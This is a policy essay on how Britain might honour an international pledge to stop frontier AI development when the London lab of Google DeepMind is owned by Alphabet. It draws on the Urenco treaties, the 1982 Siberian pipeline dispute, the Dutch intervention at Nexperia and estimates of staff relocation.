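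The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), known as the Treaty of Almelo, bars the joint enterprises of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The ban covers Urenco's British plant as well as its German and Dutch ones, even though Britain may lawfully make such weapons. Urenco therefore follows the stricter countries' rule in all three countries, whereas letting Alphabet take an American exemption to London would extend the looser country's rule.

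The treaty also created a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. It decides whether technology may leave the three countries, where major plants may go and whether the company's ownership may change. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto, and the company must obey its directives. Britain had no such veto when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Urenco needed more than an American licence to build a plant in the United States. An earlier agreement, published in the treaty series of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), let the company share only the information it needed to apply for the licence. A fuller treaty followed in 1992, and Germany published the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). In it, the three European governments and the American government all agree to the transfer of the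 technology to the United States. Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, operates under this treaty.

The 1992 treaty allows the United States to use the European technology only for peaceful purposes. The same condition covers the plant, the uranium it enriches and any plutonium that a reactor later makes from that uranium. The United States also may not pass the technology to a country outside the agreement. American officials have accordingly treated fuel from the plant as unavailable for producing tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, even though the United States is free to make such weapons without European technology.

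Britain could try something similar with London's research, letting the office send new methods to Google LLC on condition that Google used them only in certain models or only for safety work. Britain would then have some influence over what the Americans did under their exemption, as long as Google wanted London's ideas enough to accept the conditions.

Checking compliance would be much harder than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and governments track which batches carry which conditions. Once Google has used a method from London to train Gemini, nobody can identify the part of the weights that came from London. If Google broke the conditions, removing the method's influence might require retraining the model without it.

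The American government would also still handle enforcement inside the United States. Under the 1992 treaty, if someone there leaks classified centrifuge information, only the American government can investigate and prosecute. It must try to give the Europeans a chance to present their evidence to the prosecutors, and tell them the result. Britain could hardly expect a larger role in enforcement under an AI agreement.

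Urenco's governments had two other advantages. They classified the technology before the company existed, whereas Google and its competitors have already published many of the methods behind frontier AI. They also wanted Urenco to succeed and wrote the treaties to help it expand under supervision, while a British pledge would require the London office to give up its most valuable work.

### Exempting a firm, a site or a project

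An exemption for a firm would be the simplest to write. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), which governs any further centrifuge plants in the United States, defines Urenco to include its affiliates, subsidiaries and legal successors. If an AI treaty defined Alphabet in the same way and exempted it, the exemption would cover the London office and every British start-up that Alphabet later bought. Anthropic and OpenAI would demand the same treatment for their London offices, and Britain's pledge would soon apply only to companies that were not at the frontier.

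The Urenco definition leaves out one company, a technology business that Urenco half owns. An AI treaty could likewise exempt Alphabet but not its subsidiary DeepMind Technologies Limited. However, that subsidiary has no employees, so the treaty would have to exclude all of Alphabet's work in Britain from the exemption.

A site exemption would name particular data centres in the United States. The 1992 treaty did this by permitting a single plant, and the later agreement excludes that plant by name so that the two sets of rules don't overlap. Inspectors would know which buildings to visit, and training at Waltham Cross would clearly be outside the exemption. The drafters would also need to specify who could log in, including whether someone in London may operate machines in a named building in Ohio.

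An exemption for a project could include explicit terms for London. It might name a model, set a maximum amount of computation and an end date, and list the places where people could work on it. It could allow London staff to do safety testing but not to write training code. However, Gemini is a series of models that share code, data and researchers, so Google could describe almost any new work as part of the exempt project. Someone outside the company would therefore have to approve each version.

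A British government that took its pledge seriously would probably do best with an exemption for named American sites and a sentence confirming that every other member must still stop forbidden work on its own territory. That would leave the American programme alone and give Britain a clear duty to stop such work in London. Alphabet would oppose it, and Washington might too if it thought the London researchers were important to staying ahead of China.

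### A British-American side agreement

Britain and the United States could sign a side agreement specifying which London teams might work with exempt American projects, what code could move between the two countries and which government would inspect the work. They already have agreements of this kind for nuclear technology. As Britain prepared to leave Euratom, the European nuclear authority, the two countries affirmed in a cooperation agreement that their work under the 1992 Urenco treaty would continue (UK government, 2018).

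Two countries cannot always release each other from commitments they have also made to others. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two members may change a treaty between themselves if the treaty provides for it. Otherwise, they may do so only if the treaty does not prohibit the change, the other members' rights are unaffected and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. If China had accepted limits partly because Britain was giving up frontier AI, a side agreement that let the London lab continue that work would probably fail those conditions. The main treaty would therefore need to authorise the side agreement and set limits on it.

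Delay would be another problem. The 1992 Urenco treaty took two and a half years to come into force, and the later agreement on American plants took eleven months. Google released several generations of Gemini in less than two and a half years. Britain and the United States could follow the 1990 agreement on licensing information, which let a limited exchange begin while the governments negotiated the rest. They could allow joint safety testing first and leave harder questions, such as training code, until later.

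### Separating London from the exempt programme

Alphabet could also keep the London office but cut it off from frontier development. Urenco's technology business is a precedent for this too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Urenco transferred more than three decades of enrichment know-how to a separate company, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with the French firm Areva, now Orano. ETC then licensed the technology to both owners.

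The treaty behind this arrangement, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the governments to ensure that nobody gets access to ETC's classified information merely by owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly. A similar rule could let Alphabet own a London research company without receiving any frontier research from it. The rule would also have to prevent the London company from receiving Gemini's training code.

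The MIRI draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided that it does not advance general abilities. Much of the London lab's work on proteins, DNA and weather forecasting could therefore continue. Its AI co-scientist might be harder to classify, because it relies on Gemini and improvements to it could be useful well beyond science.

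Keeping the two sides apart would be difficult. ETC works with classified information, and government agencies decide who may see it, while Google's researchers share code and documents across the lab. A former Gemini engineer who moved to weather forecasting could still answer a former colleague's question about a training run. The MIRI draft would allow auditors to work inside organisations that once did frontier research, and officials to interview researchers and track where they worked. Britain could apply those measures to the London office, but it would have to accept American and Chinese auditors there or persuade the other members to trust British ones.

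## What happens if London and Washington give contrary orders

Cutting the London office off from Gemini would be simplest if both governments agreed to it. If they disagreed, Alphabet could receive conflicting British and American orders about the same work.

In the milder conflict, Britain forbids something that Washington permits but does not require. If Parliament bans the London staff from working on a Gemini run, while the American exemption lets the run go ahead in Ohio, Alphabet can comply with both governments by stopping the work in London and continuing it in Ohio.

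The harder conflict arises when Washington demands work that Britain forbids. Suppose the Pentagon uses the Defense Production Act to order a modified version of Gemini by a fixed date. Google could satisfy both governments if its staff in California could do the job. But if only a London team knew how to make the change in time, Google would have to miss the American deadline or ask that team to break British law. A British ban that covered citizens abroad would cause a similar problem in California, where Google would have to take its British engineers off the order.

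American law gives Google some help. The American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, an influential guide for judges, says that a state generally may not require people to do in another country what that country forbids. Judges treat this as a principle to weigh, so Google could not count on it. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from liability for complying with an order, but a British court could ignore that protection.

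In practice the London team would probably stop, because Britain could prosecute them and the United States could not. Google's executives in California would obey Washington as far as they could with their remaining staff.

### The Siberian pipeline

Britain and the United States gave contrary orders to the same companies in 1982. The Soviet Union was using European equipment to build a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan embargoed sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the embargo to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, as he recounted in an address (Reagan Library, *November 13, 1982*, 1982).

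One of the licensees was John Brown Engineering, a British company in Clydebank that built turbines with parts from General Electric. Washington based its claim of authority over the company on a contract clause, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and not on ownership. Since the early 1950s, such clauses had required foreign buyers and licensees of American technology to follow American rules when they sold the resulting products to other countries. John Brown's pipeline orders were worth more than £100 million, about half the British total, according to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament's debates.

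The UK Parliament's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* (1980) lets a minister direct people who do business in Britain not to comply with a foreign measure on international trade. The minister must first make an order naming the measure as one that threatens British trading interests. Anyone who disobeys the direction can face an unlimited fine.

Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, took the first step on 30 June. On 2 August he directed John Brown and three other companies to ignore the embargo, which he called "an unacceptable extension of American extra-territorial jurisdiction". According to Hansard, he limited the directions to four companies because he did not want to escalate the dispute. Hansard also shows why he acted. One peer put the jobs at stake at about 3,000, and another said that nearly a fifth of Clydebank was unemployed.

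On 9 September a Soviet ship left Glasgow carrying six John Brown turbines with General Electric rotors and blades. American officials in London expected penalties within hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982). The US Commerce Department barred companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany from receiving American exports. It had first denied two companies in France all American products, but the administration soon decided this was too sweeping and limited the ban to oil and gas equipment and technology (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*).

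British ministers did not offer to cover the companies' losses. In October they told Parliament that the effect on individual firms was "primarily a matter for the firms concerned" (Hansard, *Siberian Pipeline Project*, 1982). They kept issuing directions, and the seventh company received one on 2 November, according to a minister's list in Hansard (1993).

Eleven days later Reagan lifted the sanctions. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had negotiated an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc and credit for it, and Reagan wrote in his diary that this was "more effective than our pipe line sanctions" (Reagan Foundation's *Diary Entry* (1982)). France announced it was not a party to the agreement. The British directions had got the turbines onto a ship, but the penalties ended only through diplomacy.

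### Why a lab is harder to protect than a turbine factory

The British direction required John Brown to deliver turbines it already wanted to deliver for commercial reasons, and gave it a legal excuse for disobeying Washington. A pledge to forgo frontier AI would require Alphabet to give up work it wants to continue, so the company would look for ways around the British order rather than use it to justify defying Washington.

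The six turbines were also in Scotland, with their American parts already fitted. Once they had been shipped, Washington could punish the company but could not get them back. By contrast, DeepMind's London researchers depend every day on Google's code and TPUs, and Google can cut off their access to both from its offices in California.

The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, was closer to Google DeepMind's position. The French government ordered it to ship finished compressors for the pipeline, and it obeyed. After the American penalty, the parent cut off the subsidiary's access to a computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data its engineers relied on, and France could not restore that access.

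The 1980 Act would therefore add little to a British pledge. A minister could direct DeepMind Technologies Limited not to obey an American order to resume forbidden work, but the ban would already forbid that work. The Act also covers only what people do outside the foreign country's territory, so a minister could not use it to tell Google LLC what to do in Ohio. Finally, the Act concerns measures that regulate international trade, and an American order to produce a model for the Pentagon might not count as one.

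The Act might be more useful if Washington stopped the London office from doing something Britain wanted, such as safety research with the AI Security Institute. But ministers have rarely used it. By March 1993 they had made orders in four disputes, including those over the pipeline and the American embargo on Cuba.

### What the Dutch could seize at Nexperia

A government can also try to take control of the company itself. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952, over allegations that Nexperia's chief executive was trying to transfer its technology and assets to a foreign entity (Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after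 talks with China* (2025)).

The United States played a part in the timing of the Dutch order. It had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, in December 2024. According to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025), a rule extending those restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm came out on the same day as the order.

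The order let the minister block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European company, while ordinary production continued (Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025)). He did not take ownership of the company. Just Auto reported that for a year Nexperia needed his consent to move parts of the business or dismiss executives.

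The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes over how companies are run, went further after members of Nexperia's board asked it to step in. It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a director with a decisive vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Dutch government says it had no part in those decisions.

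These measures gave the Dutch side control of the company's votes, management and European operations, but not of the factory in Dongguan, in southern China, which packaged roughly 70% of Nexperia's chips. On 4 October China blocked exports of the finished products, and European carmakers began to worry about running out. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in place.

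A year later, the two halves of the company are in dispute. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech and local managers have in effect separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the group, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

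On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in a Dongguan lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. The court's officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a stake, though they deny trying to expropriate Wingtech (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, about $300 million.

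Britain could pass a law to do something similar. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law on a single Saturday giving ministers power over British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe. The furnaces were in England, so whoever controlled the site could keep them running.

If Britain seized DeepMind Technologies Limited in the same way, it would get a company with no researchers and no valuable computers, and Alphabet could cancel the company's research contract the next day. Britain could also seize the English company that employs the researchers, if there is one, but they would still have no TPUs to use.

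Britain could also keep its pledge without seizing anything, by banning the work it wanted stopped at the London lab and backing the ban with criminal penalties. The Dutch, by contrast, wanted Nexperia's production to continue. The rule worth copying from the Dutch order is the one against moving parts of the business without consent. It could delay a transfer of patents or equipment, but it could not keep staff from leaving. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Britain has ratified, people are free to leave any country, with narrow exceptions.

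### The move to California

Google has been moving the lab's leadership to California, though no ban has forced it to. Koray Kavukcuoglu moved there before he took charge of the lab in August. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding effort, also moved there from Britain, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Many of the leaders who work on Gemini are now in one place. The report's sources said that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated people on both.

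London staff described a continuing "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View, Nolan reported. Google replied that London remains an important hub.

The evidence is much better for leaders than for ordinary researchers. The reports name only a few people who moved within Google. Zeki Data's figures, which Nolan published, cover arrivals and departures for the whole lab. It hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three have offices in London, so someone who leaves Google DeepMind may stay in Britain.

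Some of the best-known people to leave DeepMind have stayed in London. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence there with $1.1 billion of initial funding. Simon Bouton, who oversees the lab's operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, another London start-up.

The change of leadership in August upset people in Britain all the same. A Bloomberg column, republished by ThePrint as *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), argued that the location of the top job matters because other well-paid jobs, and then other companies, tend to gather around it. But the columnist did not blame Alphabet, which had bought the right to run DeepMind as it pleased. The columnist proposed a better supply of British capital, so that the next such company would have less reason to sell.

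The column also warned that promises to keep jobs in Britain after a takeover are usually temporary or easy to fudge. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it gave a binding undertaking to double Arm's British staff within five years. SoftBank met that target, but Arm announced large job cuts a few months after the undertaking expired. Google gave no comparable undertaking for DeepMind.

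### What could follow, and how quickly

If Britain announced a pledge, some parts of the lab could leave before Parliament finished debating it. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| | Time needed | What could cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Access to code and TPUs | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Model weights | Hours | A British export control, if ministers had already imposed one |
| Contracts between Alphabet companies | Days or weeks | Tax advice, and British review of some transfers |
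| Leadership of a project | Weeks | Little, since most Gemini leaders are already in California |
| One willing researcher | Two to six months | A visa, a notice period and somewhere to live |
| A whole team | Up to a year, perhaps never complete | Members who refuse to go |

Most of the London staff would need an American visa. The obvious one is the L-1, which lets a company transfer employees from a foreign office. It has no annual limit, and employees' spouses may work in the United States. But employees must have worked for the group abroad for at least a year out of the previous three, so recent recruits would not qualify. The better-known H-1B visa has an annual limit and a lottery, and in September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new applicants.

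Families would take longer to move. A researcher might have a partner with a career in London, children about to sit exams, or parents who need care. Some staff came to Britain from other countries and might prefer to go home. Google could offer them work at its offices in Zurich or Paris, but only if Switzerland or France had not made the same pledge as Britain.

Washington would also have a say, because it decides who gets a visa. It could process applications quickly if it wanted the London researchers in California, but if it continued to tighten immigration, it could end up blocking the people its own exempt programme needed.

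### Would Gemini slow down?

One view is that a pledge would move jobs out of Britain but have little effect on which models are built. The chips and the senior managers are already in the United States, and colleagues there could use any TPUs that London gave up. Competitors would also be glad to hire researchers willing to move, so even someone who left Google might end up doing similar work in San Francisco.

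The opposing view starts from the scarcity of people who can train frontier models. Demis Hassabis has said that he stayed in London because it had "incredible talent that was being overlooked in the U.S.", and that the lab has "thousands of researchers" there (Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). American companies have since opened offices in London to hire from that talent. This suggests that many of these people won't move to California, since the companies could otherwise have hired them without opening London offices.

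When employers move, they often lose more people than they expect. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the staff left rather than go. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the agencies rebuilt their numbers within about two years, but with much less experienced people, and that their output fell in the meantime. Google pays far better than a government department and could offer people more to move, but it would be asking them to move across an ocean.

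As a rough calculation, suppose 1,500 of the lab's 6,000 staff work in Britain, all on work the pledge forbids, and half refuse to move. Google would lose 750 people. If the whole lab grew at the 27% a year that Zeki found for its researchers and engineers, it would add 1,620 people a year and replace those 750 in a little under six months.

The real loss could be smaller than that estimate, because many of the London staff work on science or safety, which a pledge might allow. It could also be larger, because new recruits would not immediately know what the people who left knew, and hiring has become harder since 2023. Zeki also found that specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of those leaving the lab but only 15.6% of those joining it.

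A six-month delay would not be extraordinary, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late this year with the London office open and no ban in force. Whether a similar delay would be worthwhile depends on what other governments and labs did with the time. Anthropic and OpenAI would continue under the American exemption, so delaying Gemini alone might not slow frontier AI development at all.

On present evidence, a pledge would probably move much of the work and slow some of it, with a larger effect in the first year than later. The best check would be Google's own records, which would show which teams wrote and maintain the code for each stage of Gemini's training, where those people live, and how long the work stalls when one of them is away. Britain's tax authority has payroll records that would at least settle how many people Alphabet's companies employ in London, though confidentiality rules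 limit who may see them.

A confidential survey could ask the researchers whether they would move, and on what terms, but some who say they would never leave might change their minds when they see an offer. The relocations Google has already made would be more reliable evidence. If Google disclosed how many London staff it had asked to relocate since 2025, how many had agreed, and whether their projects sped up or slowed down, outsiders could replace most of the guesses above with figures.

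### What each side could threaten

Britain would have to negotiate with Washington over much more than one lab, because talks about AI easily become tied to other technologies and to investment. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum the two governments announced in September 2025, covers quantum technology and nuclear energy as well as AI. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave promised investments worth a combined £31 billion, mostly in AI infrastructure.

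*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal stalled almost at once because of disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks resumed in February 2026 but have not settled the tax or the safety rules. OpenAI has pulled out of its part of the investment, and Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

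Britain has kept the tax so far, though Andy Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss it. Ministers can evidently resist American pressure for some time, but they have more reason to defend a tax that raises money every year than a pledge that would cost money. If Washington objected to losing the London researchers, it could threaten tariffs, slow the supply of chips or withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, as it briefly did in September.

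Britain could reply that the institute's work is useful to the United States too, an argument that may have helped to reverse the September request. It could also offer to allow some joint work in exchange for access to American models. Its threat to stop the London lab's frontier work would be strongest before the pledge took effect, while Google still needed the people there, and would lose its force once Google had moved or replaced them.

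Alphabet would be comfortably placed between the two governments, because it could tell London that a pledge would drive away jobs and investment, and tell Washington that it needed help with visas. But it has reasons to avoid a fight with Britain. It has just opened an office in London, and in a fight it would lose some of its best researchers. A government that had gone this far might also restrict its sales next.

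If Washington demanded what Britain forbade, the 1982 pipeline affair suggests that the two governments would settle the dispute between themselves, but only after companies had borne some of the losses. In 1982 Britain had three large European allies on its side, and Reagan needed all of them against the Soviet Union. Britain would have less leverage if it had made its AI pledge alone. If dozens of countries had made the same pledge, Washington would find it harder to single Britain out.

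### What Britain would give up

Britain has no control over Gemini to give up. It lost the chance to secure any in 2014, when ministers let Google buy DeepMind without conditions. If Britain gave up frontier AI, it would lose the benefits of having the work done nearby.

The most measurable benefit is tax revenue. If most of the £1 billion in staff costs that DeepMind Technologies Limited reported for 2024 was pay that Britain could tax, the Treasury collected several hundred million pounds from it. A pledge would put only part of this revenue at risk, since work on proteins, weather and safety could stay in Britain.

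Britain's influence is harder to measure. Hassabis argued in March 2025 that Britain had to be at the forefront of AI "to influence how these technologies end up getting deployed", as Sandle reported for Reuters. Having the lab in London has given ministers contacts there and the AI Security Institute a pool of experts to recruit from. But it did not get the institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or stop the Pentagon contract. If the lab's decisions continue to move to California, Britain will lose much of this influence whether or not it makes a pledge.

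The institute would remain, and a state that gave up frontier development would still need it to judge other countries' models. The latest Budget put another £500 million into measures including frontier testing and cyber defence, according to the Prime Minister's Office. But testers need to understand how developers build the models, and most people learn that by building them. After a few years without frontier development in the country, the institute might have to recruit from abroad or accept that its staff knew less than the developers whose models they were checking.

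Britain would also become more dependent on foreign suppliers. The founder of GOV.UK has warned that the country risks becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies (Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). Google DeepMind does little to reduce that dependence today, because Google can withdraw Gemini from Britain whether or not Londoners helped to build it. A pledge would rule out a British-owned developer, which could reduce that dependence.

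Companies other than Google DeepMind might therefore lose the most. Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5.1 billion, is based in London, as is its founder. If its research counted as frontier AI, Britain could stop it far more easily than it could stop Gemini, and there would be no American parent company to continue the work. The founder and investors would have to choose between changing the research and moving the company abroad, and they would probably want to decide before the pledge became law.
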